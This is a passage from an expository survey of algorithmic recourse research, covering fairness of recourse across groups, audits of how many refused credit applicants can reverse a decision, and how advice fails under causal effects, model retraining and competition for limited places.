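Gupta and colleagues give two training methods. One is for support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. It adds a penalty for the gap in average distance, and a setting controls how heavily the penalty counts against accuracy. The gap depends on whom the classifier refuses, which changes whenever the boundary moves, so training takes several rounds, each using the refusals from the previous one.

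A lender that uses income alone can only raise or lower the cutoff. Wherever it sets the cutoff, the refused members of group B remain $1,500 further from it on average than those of group A, as long as the lender approves some people and refuses others in both groups. With two or more features, the lender can also tilt the boundary towards the group that is further away.

The other method is for classifiers whose formula is unavailable or too complicated to give a distance directly. It estimates each refused person's distance by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's decisions, then retrains the classifier with less weight on people who are further away. If the nearest refused person is at distance 0.2, someone at 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An error on that person's label then adds less to the training loss, so the classifier's boundary tends to shift towards them.

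They tried both methods on four datasets. Three concern credit. The fourth, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, concerns whether defendants reoffend. The table shows how much the average gap shrank among the people used for training and among those held back for testing:

| Dataset and groups compared | Linear support vector machine: training / test | Polynomial (curved) version: training / test | Three other classifiers: test |
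|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (women and men) | 80% / 0% | 91% / 23% | 42–60% |
| Credit card defaults (married and other) | 52% / 29% | 51% / 50% | 95–100% |
| ProPublica (women and men) | 84% / 16% | 99% / 23% | 43–56% |
| Give Me Some Credit (under 35 and older) | 90% / 9% | 100% / 55% | 14–100% |

The test figures matter more, because a lender wants equal recourse for future applicants. With the linear version, the gap shrank by 80% or more in training on three datasets, but by at most 16% on those datasets' test sets. This may be partly because the test sets were small. Three of the datasets supplied only 1,000 people each, which left 200 for testing, and the gap depends only on the refused members of each group, so a few people can change it a lot.

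Accuracy fell by no more than 1% with support vector machines. With the other classifiers, it usually fell by no more than 2%, but the loss reached about 7% on two datasets.

Later tests were less favourable. On artificial data where a linear rule was appropriate, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that the method for support vector machines reached only 66–68% accuracy, while ordinary versions reached 86–90%. On data that called for a curved boundary, it was almost as accurate as the ordinary versions. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), Bell, Fonseca and colleagues used the method to retrain a classifier repeatedly as simulated applicants followed its advice. In one experiment, the boundary gradually turned round until people had to make their features worse to be approved.

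### Does equal recourse lower the bar?

Critics may object that a lender who moves the boundary towards a group is lowering the bar for the disadvantaged. Gupta and colleagues "strenuously push back" against this objection, which they say assumes the bar was correct in the first place. The existing bar may itself be evidence of structural disadvantage.

This reply works well for group F, where half of the refused people would have repaid, so approving them would correct the lender's mistakes. It doesn't work the same way for groups A and B, because the cutoff perfectly separates borrowers who would repay from those who would default. The lender could equalize the distances by keeping the cutoff for group A and lowering it by $3,000 for group B. The few people it still refused in group B would then be $500 short on average, like those in group A. But it would also lend to the three-eighths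 of group B with incomes up to $3,000 below the original cutoff, all of whom would default. It would also be deciding by group membership, which non-discrimination usually forbids.

Even a cutoff that predicts repayment perfectly can reflect disadvantage if past injustice is why some people's incomes are low. That is a reason to help them, though not necessarily by lending them money they can't repay. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that constraining the classifier puts the cost on the lender, and they suggest public subsidies as an alternative. In their bell-curve example, everyone in the more spread-out group who falls below a threshold receives a fixed sum, just small enough that it lifts nobody over the lender's cutoff. The most effective version of this subsidy closes about 85% of the gap between the groups in the example.

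For group B, the scheme could pay $2,000 a month to everyone who is more than $2,000 short. The average shortfall would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 without the lender having to change any decisions. But someone who was $2,100 short would end up $100 short, overtaking someone who was $1,900 short and got nothing. A subsidy that tapered off would avoid this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues question whether everyone in a subgroup should be treated the same way, and suggest using differences in individuals' recourse costs to decide whom to help.

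### The same person in another group

Distance also fails to account for how changing one feature can change others, as Mario's raise did in the earlier example. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace distance with the minimum cost of an action that would reverse the refusal, using a causal model to include the action's effects on other features. Their group-level definition requires this cost to be the same on average for the refused members of every group.

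Their individual-level definition is stricter. It compares each person with a "counterfactual twin" who belongs to a different group and otherwise differs only in what group membership causes. Recourse is fair to that person if it would take the twin the same effort. By this definition, recourse is unfair to the job-seeker with the ethnic name, because a twin with a favoured name would not need it.

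Group averages can be equal even when every individual is treated unfairly in this sense. In the paper's proof, people have a single feature that is either 0 or 1, and the classifier approves those with a 1. Each person would have the opposite value if they belonged to the other group. Half of each group has a 1, so approval rates and average distances are equal across the groups, but everyone the classifier refuses would have been approved if they had belonged to the other group.

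Counterfactual fairness requires the classifier to give a person and their twin the same decision. This doesn't guarantee fair recourse either. Suppose belonging to group B instead of group A multiplies a person's X by four. The sign of X stays the same, so the decision does too, but somebody who is $200 short in group A would be $800 short in group B. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeats the point that a counterfactually fair model can burden groups unequally.

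Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a classifier gives individually fair recourse if it uses only features that group membership doesn't influence, and if being in another group wouldn't change which actions a person can take or how difficult they are. Both conditions are hard to meet. Sex, age and ethnicity influence so much that few useful features may be left. In the artificial data with a linear rule, accuracy fell to between 65% and 67% when classifiers used only features that group membership didn't influence. They kept almost all of their accuracy when they also used the part of each remaining feature that group membership had not caused, but the experiment supplied the true values of those parts. A real lender would have to infer them from assumptions it can't test. The second condition fails wherever the law or social pressure keeps a group out of certain jobs or qualifications.

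They also applied the definitions to Adult, a set of more than 45,000 US census records that researchers use to predict who has a high income. Their classifier ignored sex, age and nationality. For a married woman aged 38 or over who was not from the US and worked 25 hours a week without pay, the recommended action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Her twin, a US man, would have had to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5. The difference of about 61.5 was the largest they found.

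That number depends heavily on the units. The cost of 67 is 92 hours minus 25, while a professional degree is only a few steps up the education scale, so the formula makes years of study look about twelve times easier than longer hours. The two recommendations are better evidence than the numbers. One twin has a long but recognisable route to a higher income, while the other would have to work more than 13 hours a day, seven days a week. Still, the comparison depends on an assumed causal model and on recourse computed for only 80 people and their twins.

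### Effort over several attempts

Bell and colleagues start with the example of two students, Anne and Dawn, who apply repeatedly to a gifted programme. Anne starts just below the cutoff and Dawn well below it, probably because of their families' circumstances. Both work hard and improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn is still rejected after three more attempts.

Bell and colleagues judge such cases by substantive equality of opportunity, which holds that people should not lose out because of circumstances they didn't choose, but should be rewarded for effort. They follow the economist John Roemer, who would compare people only with others from the same circumstances. They propose two measures for groups. Effort-to-recourse is the average total improvement made by people who were refused and later succeeded, and time-to-recourse is the average number of rounds it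 took them.

They then simulated a 20-round competition that began with 1,000 applicants. Each round had 100 places and added 100 new applicants. High performers in both groups had similar scores, but weaker performers in the disadvantaged group started with lower scores than those in the other group. Overall, the groups had nearly equal selection rates, so the process satisfied demographic parity.

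When the weaker performers in the disadvantaged group started three standard deviations behind and both groups made the same effort per round, successful members of the disadvantaged group needed 1.64 times as much effort and about 1.6 more rounds. When Bell and colleagues doubled the disadvantaged group's expected effort per round, its members succeeded about as quickly as the others.

The proposed remedy fills the places separately within each group, in proportion to the group's size. When both groups made equal effort, this reduced the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and nearly eliminated the difference in time. When the simulation assumed that members of the disadvantaged group put in twice as much effort in each round, however, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.61 to 1.67. Under that assumption, the ratio probably could not have come close to 1.

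Selecting within groups fits Roemer's view, but it explicitly uses group membership to decide who gets a place, so an organisation can't adopt it where the law forbids that. Bell and colleagues also suggest judging returning applicants by how much they have improved. This would reward Dawn without using her group membership, though they acknowledge that rewarding effort can mean choosing people with lower scores.

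### Counting who needs recourse in the first place

All the averages so far cover only people who were refused or who later succeeded. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that these averages don't show how many people a classifier burdens. If it refuses 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another of the same size, equal averages don't make the two groups equally well off.

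They propose two measures:

- **Expected recourse cost:** the average cost among a group's refused members, multiplied by the share of the group that is refused.
- **Social burden:** the average cost among a group's wrongly refused members, multiplied by the share of its qualified members that is refused.

The income examples show how much depends on the choice of measure. Each cell gives the first group's figure and then the second's:

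| | A and B | C and D | E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50%, 50% | 75%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 67% |
| Average shortfall of refused people | $500, $2,000 | $500, $500 | $500, $500 |
| Expected recourse cost | $250, $1,000 | $125, $250 | $250, $250 |
| Social burden | $0, $0 | $0, $0 | $0, $167 |

Expected recourse cost shows the inequality between A and B and between C and D. Social burden is zero for those four groups because the lender makes no errors there, and it captures only the burden on the wrongly refused members of group F. It is a good measure of how much a classifier's mistakes burden qualified people, but it can't replace a measure of recourse for people whom the lender was right to refuse. It also misses the inequality in the founding example of unequal recourse, which has two different spreads of income.

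Barrainkua and colleagues also distrust gaps between groups, since an organisation can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. They prefer to reduce the burden on the group with the heaviest one. Their training procedure, MISOB, repeatedly estimates how hard it would be for each qualified person to get approved, then retrains the classifier with extra weight on those for whom it would be hardest. It doesn't require data on race or sex, and unlike Gupta and colleagues' reweighting method, it is designed to help people the classifier should have approved.

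On the Adult data, MISOB reduced the burden on the worst-off racial group from 1.28 to 0.79, as measured with the recourse method of Wachter and colleagues. But the gap in burden between racial groups grew from 0.01 to 0.16, because some groups gained more than others. Overall accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. Between women and men, the lower approval rate rose from 6% to 10%, while the gap grew from 7 to 17 percentage points. This is worse by the standard of demographic parity but better for the worst-off group.

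Barrainkua and colleagues also compared MISOB with a standard correction that adjusts decisions to meet equality of opportunity. The correction increased the burden in most of their tests, and they conclude that making predictions fairer can make recourse less fair. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, in the comparison between women and men, their figures show that the corrected classifier approved nobody in either group. Approving nobody trivially satisfies equality of opportunity but leaves every qualified person needing recourse. A correction that still approved people might have done better.

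### Advice that suits the majority

Advice can also become less fair when researchers try to make it more reliable. Because lenders update their models, some methods look for "robust" changes that most plausible future models would accept. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that such changes lead people towards profiles common among successful applicants in the data. These profiles usually belong to the majority. In hiring, robust advice might favour a formal degree and an unbroken career over self-taught skills.

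In 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets, most of the datasets that could be tested for fairness showed the same pattern: methods and settings whose advice more often still worked after a model update also tended to produce larger differences between groups in the effort recourse required. These are correlations across different algorithms and classifiers, so they don't isolate the effect of robustness. But the differences sometimes kept growing after the advice had stopped becoming more reliable, which suggests that some of the extra demands on applicants achieved nothing.

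Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the work of keeping its recommendations valid. When it updates its model, it could train several that predict about equally well and use the one under which the most recommendations would still lead to approval. If half of all acceptable models would approve an applicant who has followed the advice, the chance that at least one of three models picked at random would do so is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. However, the lender can use only one model for everybody, and the one that approves Mario may refuse somebody else who did what the lender recommended. This approach also helps applicants only with that lender, whereas robust advice is more likely to help them elsewhere.

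## Audits of models: how many refused people have any recourse

Comparing how difficult recourse is for different groups assumes that people have some recourse. To count how many do, researchers audit a model by running it on many people's records, picking out the people it would refuse, and checking whether each could reverse the refusal through any feasible action.

### The first audit

Spangher and Ustun published the first audit of this kind in a 2018 workshop paper. They trained models on 30,000 credit card records to predict who would default on an upcoming payment. The records had 16 features, covering spending and payment patterns, education, credit history, age and marital status. They assumed that people could change their spending and payments and gain education, but treated everything else as fixed.

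All nine models were logistic regressions, linear classifiers that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. They differed only in the strength of a penalty on the size of the weights, a routine way to keep a model simple. A strong penalty of this type sets the smaller weights to exactly zero, so those features have no effect on the prediction.

Strengthening the penalty barely changed how often the models made mistakes, but it left far fewer refused people with recourse. With a weak penalty, all of them had it. As the penalty grew, the median change needed by those who still had recourse rose from 20 to 39 percentile points. Someone at the 30th percentile of a feature, for example, might have needed to reach the 50th under one model and the 69th under another. The medians leave out everyone without recourse, so they probably understate how much worse off refused people became.

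An invented example shows how a penalty can do this. A lender starts each applicant at 1 point, takes off 3 if they have ever defaulted, adds 0.5 for each of the last six months in which they cleared their card balance, and approves anyone with zero or more. Someone with a past default and no cleared months has −2 points, so they need four such months. Now suppose a penalty shrinks both coefficients by the same amount:

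| Shrinkage | Past default | Each cleared month | Cleared months needed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | +0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −2.9 | +0.4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | −2.8 | +0.3 | 6 |
| 0.3 | −2.7 | +0.2 | 9, so no recourse |

The penalty keeps the stronger predictor, which here is the one that nobody can change. If people could change the strongest predictors, the same penalty might remove the immutable features first. Spangher and Ustun claim only that a routine penalty setting can reduce recourse without anyone noticing, not that penalties reduce recourse in general.

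In the full paper, Ustun and colleagues repeated the audit with different assumptions about which features people can change, and traced the problem to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording only recent defaults, so that people could recover with time. They also give a check that needs no solver. If people can change every feature that a linear classifier uses, and the classifier approves somebody, then everyone has recourse, because a refused person could take on the profile of an approved one.

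### People missing from the training data

Young adults often have too little credit history to get loans, so lenders have few records of how they repay. To test how this lack of records affects recourse, Ustun and colleagues used Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 people that records whether each ran into financial distress within two years. They trained one model on 112,500 of these people and another on the same group without its 14,380 members under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of applicants.

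For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the model trained on everyone and 0.66 under the model trained without data on people their age. Costs for other age groups differed less between the two models. Both audits used the same approval rate and feasible actions, so the missing data probably caused the difference.

The flipsets from this experiment are less reassuring. A 28-year-old had four options under the complete model and one under the other, but the suggested changes included erasing a payment that had been 30 to 59 days late, which nobody can do, and adding one that was 60 to 89 days late, which no lender would want to recommend. The software could suggest these changes because the audit treated every feature except age and number of dependants as actionable.

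### Checking any model with reachable sets

The solver in these audits can prove that a person has no recourse only if the classifier is linear. To audit other models, Kothari and colleagues first list every profile the person could reach, which they call the reachable set, without using the model. They then run the model on each profile. The person has recourse if the model approves any of them, and has none if the list is complete and the model refuses them all.

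To build the list, the software finds the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints, records the resulting profile, excludes that change, and repeats until no changes remain. The number of profiles can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the software works separately on groups of features that don't constrain each other and combines the results. A lender can reuse the finished lists for every model it considers. If a list is too long to complete and the model approves none of the profiles found so far, the method abstains.

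Sometimes a model's error rate is enough to show that a person has recourse. Suppose the data include 1,000 people who repaid, and 50 of them have profiles that Mario could reach. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of the 1,000 cannot refuse all 50, so it must approve at least one profile within his reach.

Kothari and colleagues applied the method to three public credit datasets, and *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) audited the same three. Both teams used logistic regression, XGBoost and random forests, the last two of which combine many decision trees. The table shows the percentage of refused people with no recourse. Where the teams' results differ, Kothari and colleagues' figure comes first.

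| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3%, 53.1% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1%, 11.8% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5%, 11.5% | 0.2% |

On Give Me Some Credit, each model refuses about a quarter of the people. Of those refused, roughly 4,600 have no recourse under logistic regression and about 60 have none under the random forest. The random forest's error rate is slightly higher, at 26% against 24%. On the home equity data, Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model and random forest predict about equally well, but the share of refused people without recourse is 9 percentage points higher under the random forest. A lender choosing between those two could reduce preclusion with almost no loss of accuracy.

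No type of model consistently gives the most refused people recourse, and two models of the same type can give different results. The teams' figures for logistic regression and random forests agree exactly, but one team's XGBoost model left 22% of refused people without recourse, while the other's left 53% on the same home equity data. The difference presumably comes from how they trained XGBoost.

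Kothari and colleagues argue that preclusion can also keep a lender from discovering the model's mistakes. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so someone the model will refuse whatever they do can never produce the repayment record that would show the refusal was wrong.

### Advice that nobody could follow

A tool that suggests a change for nearly everyone can make recourse look much more common than it is. Kothari and colleagues compared their results with those of two earlier tools, Ustun and colleagues' solver for linear classifiers and DiCE, which works with any type of model. Both could enforce limits on single features but not every constraint that links features, such as the fact that a person with two credit cards can't have balances on three.

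In the home equity data, DiCE offered suggestions to 57.3% of the people the XGBoost model refused. Nearly three-quarters of these suggestions were impossible because they broke a constraint, and they went to 42.1% of all refused people. DiCE found nothing for the other 42.7%, although about half of them did have recourse. With logistic regression, the linear solver gave impossible advice to 41.1% of refused people.

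The linear solver did even worse when Kothari and colleagues gave it only the simplest constraints, such as keeping immutable features fixed. It appeared to find recourse for 99.9% of refused people, but its advice was impossible to follow for 95.5%. In fact, 77.8% had recourse.

### Whether the stated reasons help

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and often choose those reasons with SHAP or LIME, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Cheon and colleagues tested how often these reasons would help an applicant get approved. They defined a feature's responsiveness score as the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would reverse the refusal.

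In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. They could reduce their loans to two, one or none. The model would approve them with two or none but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1, and age scores 0.

For logistic regression on the home equity data, 41.0% of refused people could reverse the refusal by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change at least two together, and 22.2% had no recourse. Cheon and colleagues then listed the four top-scoring features for each person, as a lender might in a notice. In 77.3% of the lists from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME, changing just one of the listed features could not reverse the refusal.

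Much of this is due to the model, since no list of single changes could have helped the 59% who needed several changes or had no recourse. Among people whom one change could help, SHAP listed a useful feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. Removing the features that nobody can change reduced SHAP's share of useless lists only from 77.3% to 70.3%. The reasons may still help people spot an error or suspect discrimination, but responsiveness scores don't measure those benefits.

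A notice can name a feature that could get an applicant approved and still mislead them if it omits how much the feature must change and in which direction. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept exact amounts, an applicant earning $4,100 a month could get approved by changing their income, but only if they earned at least $581 less. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would be approved at 66% but not at 55%.

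Choosing reasons by responsiveness score guarantees that, for each feature listed, some change to that feature alone would reverse the refusal. But a feature can score highly even if every change to it is hard, because the score doesn't measure effort. The method also gives people no reason if changing a single feature wouldn't help. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who have no recourse and alerting developers or regulators. A US lender couldn't simply withhold explanations, because refused applicants are entitled to reasons whether or not they can act on them.

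### Training a model to provide recourse

An audit can show that a finished model leaves people without recourse. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, tried to prevent this during training. Ordinary training reduces the error on each person's true outcome. Their method adds a term:

training loss = error on the true outcome + λ × error from not approving the person's best reachable profile

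The setting λ controls how much weight training gives to recourse relative to accuracy. The method reverses adversarial training, in which developers train a model to keep its answer when somebody makes small changes to the input. Here they train it to change a refusal into an approval when the person makes a permitted change.

They tested neural networks on four datasets. A person could change one or two features, each by at most three-quarters of a standard deviation.

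| Dataset | Refused people with recourse: ordinary, new | Accuracy: ordinary, new |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 21%, 50% | 83.0%, 78.7% |
| ProPublica (reoffending) | 58%, 100% | 66.7%, 56.5% |
| Bail (reoffending) | 32%, 100% | 64.3%, 62.9% |
| German credit | 80%, 86% | 60.0%, 52.7% |

Ross and colleagues say the gain came "without sacrificing performance", but accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on the ProPublica data. They rely mostly on the F1 score, which fell less. It combines the share of deserving people a model approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. Their figures also imply that the share of ProPublica defendants with a favourable prediction rose from about 72% to about 98%, so the 100% for that dataset covers only the ten or so people in each 500-person test set who still needed recourse.

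The recourse rates for the ordinary models may be too low because they depend on how thoroughly the software searches. On the German credit dataset, a slower search found recourse for 80% of the people the ordinary model refused, while a faster one found it for only 13%.

Ross and colleagues also adjust the approval threshold to give a statistical guarantee. With their settings, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of people will either be approved or have recourse, provided future applicants resemble past ones. But a lender could meet this guarantee by approving everyone. On the Adult data, adjusting the threshold reduced the new model's F1 score from 0.636 to 0.526.

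### Who decides what people can change

Before running an audit, researchers have to decide which features count as actionable, and they have decided differently about the same data. In the German credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues let applicants ask for a smaller or shorter loan, and one flipset included borrowing $3,684 instead of $7,432. Kothari and colleagues treat the amount and duration as fixed. Both choices are defensible, since people can ask for less money but a smaller loan may not pay for what they need.

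Some of the constraints that Kothari and colleagues use are open to dispute, although they intend to use only indisputable ones so that the audit can't overstate preclusion. In the German data they also fix a person's housing and type of job, though tenants sometimes buy homes and unskilled workers sometimes train. In the home equity data they hold an outside credit score fixed, even if the person pays off debts that would probably raise it. So some people the audit counts as having no recourse may have it.

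The same audits also assume that people can do things that some of them can't. With the German data, they treat everyone as able to open a current account or find a guarantor. They could therefore count Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's undocumented immigrant, whom no bank will accept, as having recourse. Any audit that treats debt as actionable could also wrongly count their borrower with an unpayable student loan.

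When stakeholders disagree about the constraints, Kothari and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with only those everyone accepts. If some people still have no recourse, that finding doesn't depend on the disputed constraints.

Upper limits on features raise a similar problem. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) extends Ustun and colleagues' result about unbounded features to newer models that use labelled examples supplied with each new case. Auditors of these models therefore still have to decide how large a pay rise is realistic.

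### Combined changes and personal limits

An auditor can tell the solver not to combine two changes that conflict, such as studying and working overtime, but only if the auditor knows about the conflict. In Cheon and colleagues' results for logistic regression on the home equity data, nearly half of the people with recourse had to change at least two features at once. Any of these people could turn out to have no recourse if the changes require the same time or money.

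The same change can also take more effort for some people than for others. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that keeping a job for a long time is much harder for people in precarious work than for people in stable jobs. A percentile cost is the same for both groups if they start from the same place and need the same number of years.

Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants about such limits in advance. They assume that applicants will answer truthfully, because false answers would get them worse advice. That is plausible if the answers affect only the advice, but applicants may be less open if they suspect that the lender will use their answers for something else.

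In one simulation, far fewer applicants could reverse a refusal when each could change only one feature instead of four. Yet the average cost of doing so rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, because the average covered only the people who still could. A low average cost is therefore weak evidence that a model treats refused people well unless the audit also reports how many have no recourse.

The count also depends on which new profiles are considered realistic. Budde and colleagues call a profile plausible if it is at least as likely, given the data, as the person's original one. When applicants could change two features, the search that required plausible profiles succeeded for 54% of them. A faster neural network that favoured plausible profiles without requiring them succeeded for 99%, but fewer than half of its recommendations led to a plausible profile. Budde and colleagues drew the applicants'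 limits at random, so these percentages show how sensitive recourse is to personal limits but don't estimate how many real applicants have it.

### The same few datasets

Ahmed and colleagues built RecourseBench partly because researchers couldn't easily tell whether a reimplemented method worked as originally reported. Earlier benchmarks compared many methods but did not systematically check this. RecourseBench sorts methods by whether the original code and data are available, reruns experiments behind each method's main claims, and measures how far the new results differ from the published ones. It keeps data, model, method and evaluation separate, so a researcher can change one without changing the others.

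This makes comparisons between methods more trustworthy, but the main tests still use four standard datasets, and the audits rely on a similarly small collection. Ustun, Kothari, Cheon and Ross and their respective colleagues all used German credit, which covers 1,000 people, and Budde and colleagues simulated applicants modelled on it. All but Ross and colleagues also used Give Me Some Credit. Because the papers share so much data, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had studied different people.

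The researchers also trained the models, so the percentages show what can happen when models are trained by common methods, not how many people real lenders leave without recourse. No audit followed refused applicants to see whether those who could have found a guarantor or paid off a card did so.

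## Theorems and simulations: whether following the advice works

An audit that finds a refused applicant has recourse shows that today's model would approve some profile within their reach. But the applicant will reapply months or years later, when their circumstances and the lender's rule may both have changed. According to *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), people who make the recommended changes are usually promised a reversal "from the same model, ceteris paribus", meaning with other things equal. Researchers have used mathematical models and simulated applicants to work out what happens when other things are not equal.

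### When one change causes another

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

income + 2 × savings ≥ 100,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant named Lena earns 60, and her savings follow the equation savings = 0.2 × income − 2. She therefore has 10 in savings and a score of 60 + 20 = 80. Advice that holds her savings fixed tells her to earn 20 more. But every extra 1 of income also adds 0.2 to her savings, which is worth 0.4 points, so it raises her score by 1.4. A raise of 20/1.4, or about 14.3, is enough. If Lena follows the simpler advice, she gets the loan but has earned $5,700 more than she needed to.

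Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a similar example, in which an explanation asks for a raise of $25,000 but somebody who saves 30% of their salary needs only $10,000. They work out the effects of an action with a structural causal model. This has one equation for each feature, which gives its value in terms of the features that cause it and a hidden term for everything the records leave out. An action is an intervention: it replaces one feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations in place. For Lena, the calculation has three steps:

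1. Infer the hidden term from her records. If savings = 0.2 × income + u, then an income of 60 and savings of 10 imply that u = −2.
2. Set her income to the proposed value, 74.3.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on income. Her savings become 0.2 × 74.3 − 2, or about 12.9, and her score reaches 100.

The hidden term u differs from person to person. Someone who also earns 60 but has savings of 14 has u = 2 and a score of 88, so they need a raise of only about 8.6.

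Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the features listed in a counterfactual explanation produces the profile it describes only if those features don't affect any others. Lena could safely follow advice to save 10 more, because savings don't affect income in this model. But a lender that gave only such advice could never suggest a second job. When features do affect each other, the advice can require more change than necessary, as it did with Lena's raise, or it can fail. For instance, rice growers might follow a recommendation to move their paddy to higher ground, but if each extra 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted harvest may not improve.

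The lender has to estimate the 0.2. If Lena would spend her whole raise on childcare, earning the advised 14.3 more would raise her score to only 94.3, and she would be refused again. Following the advice that ignored causes would have got her the loan. A causal model therefore improves advice only if it is roughly accurate for the person.

### What past data can't reveal

The calculation for Lena also assumes that her hidden term stays the same until she reapplies. Plečko and colleagues drop this assumption, which fails in their example of a student resitting an exam.

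They also give an abstract example in which past data can't settle whether advice would work. In terms of the exam, suppose the pass mark is 60. Students who skip office hours average 50 and those who attend average 60, and in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. These figures would fit equally well if attending added 10 points to everyone's score or if it reversed the order of the students, so that someone who would have scored 40 without office hours scored 70 with them.

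| Score without office hours | With office hours, if everyone gains 10 | With office hours, if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 (fail) | 70 (pass) |
| 55 | 65 (pass) | 55 (fail) |

If everyone gains 10 points, about 41% of the students who failed would pass after attending. If the order reverses, about 59% would, and if nothing carries over from the first exam to the second, 50% would. Even a randomised experiment couldn't tell these possibilities apart if it tested each student only once. A complete reversal is unlikely, but extra teaching could plausibly help weaker students more than stronger ones.

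One of Plečko and colleagues' methods avoids this problem by assuming that hidden circumstances follow the same distribution before and after the action among people with the same causal background, and that a standard formula called Frank's copula describes how closely a person's second result tracks their first. The better solution is what they call recourse data, records of the same people before and after they act. A lender could use such records to test the formula and, if it failed, to estimate the effects of its advice without using the formula. Lenders that keep the files of people who reapply already have some of these data, though people who reapply may differ from those who give up.

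Actions also take time to have an effect. A master's degree takes years to earn and may not raise a person's salary until even later. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that advice can stop working over time, whether or not it accounts for how features affect each other. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* adds that ignoring these delays risks widening inequalities for disadvantaged groups.

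### When the lender retrains its model

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, and the new model may refuse a profile that the old one recommended. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, consider it impractical for lenders to stop retraining. They propose that lenders keep a history of their recommendations and use it in retraining, so that the new model learns to approve the profiles that the old one recommended. This protects applicants, but if the lender labels a recommended profile "approve" before anyone with that profile has repaid a loan, it is training the new model on the old one's prediction instead of on evidence of repayment.

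### When places are limited

Advice can fail even if the model never changes. When the number of places is fixed, as in the earlier example of a department with 100 places, the cutoff rises as applicants improve.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies a single round of advice after which everybody competes again, including the people admitted the first time. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 200 places, and 300 of the 800 who miss out could raise their scores to either the old cutoff or a higher target. Of the 200 originally admitted, 120 score above the higher target.

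| Advice | People who follow it | Of those, admitted | Originally admitted people who lose their places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the old cutoff | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the higher target | 300 | 80, chosen by lot | 80 |
| Reach the higher target, but advise only 80 people | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Nobody who follows advice to reach the old cutoff gets in, because the 200 people originally admitted still score above it. Of the 300 people who reach the higher target, 80 get in and 220 have wasted their effort. Advising only 80 people avoids this waste but leaves the other 220 without advice they could have followed.

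Jabbari's method chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. It minimises C − λV, where C is the average cost of the changes among the people first refused, V is the share of them who end up admitted, and λ sets how much admission counts relative to cost. On four real and two synthetic datasets, advice that anticipated the rise in the cutoff succeeded significantly more often than advice to aim for the old cutoff. Individual targets could get more people admitted, but at a higher cost. A common target often gave the better trade-off when the aim was a low or medium success rate.

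V covers only people who were initially refused, so it leaves out the 80 who lose their places. The method also assumes that everyone who receives advice follows it.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated competition over repeated rounds. Successful applicants left, newcomers joined, and rejected applicants received advice based on the latest cutoff. Applicants varied in how likely they were to act and how closely they followed the advice. The paper defines the reliability of recourse as the probability that people who make the recommended change then succeed. Across 50 rounds under nine combinations of settings, recourse was rarely reliable. The result shows that advice can fail even when the flipset contains no error, but not how often real advice fails, since the researchers chose the settings.

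In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues train a system by trial and error to advise applicants on a target score that should still be high enough if they return within a set number of rounds. A system rewarded only for this reliability could set targets that almost nobody reaches, so they also reward it for feasibility, the share of people with recent advice who make the changes and reapply. In simulations where applicants can fail, delay or give up, the system balanced reliability and feasibility better than existing methods. Ceccon and colleagues describe the advice as guaranteed for the chosen period, but the evidence comes from simulated applicants whose features don't affect each other, unlike Lena's income and savings.

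Advice can also conflict when several lenders give it. Suppose two banks can each make one more loan. Bank A asks Ana and Ben for 1 unit of effort each, while bank B asks Ana for 2 units and Ben for 5. Bank A is easier for both, but only one of them can get its loan. The best joint plan sends Ben to bank A and Ana to bank B, for a total of 3 units of effort instead of the 2 they would expect from their separate flipsets.

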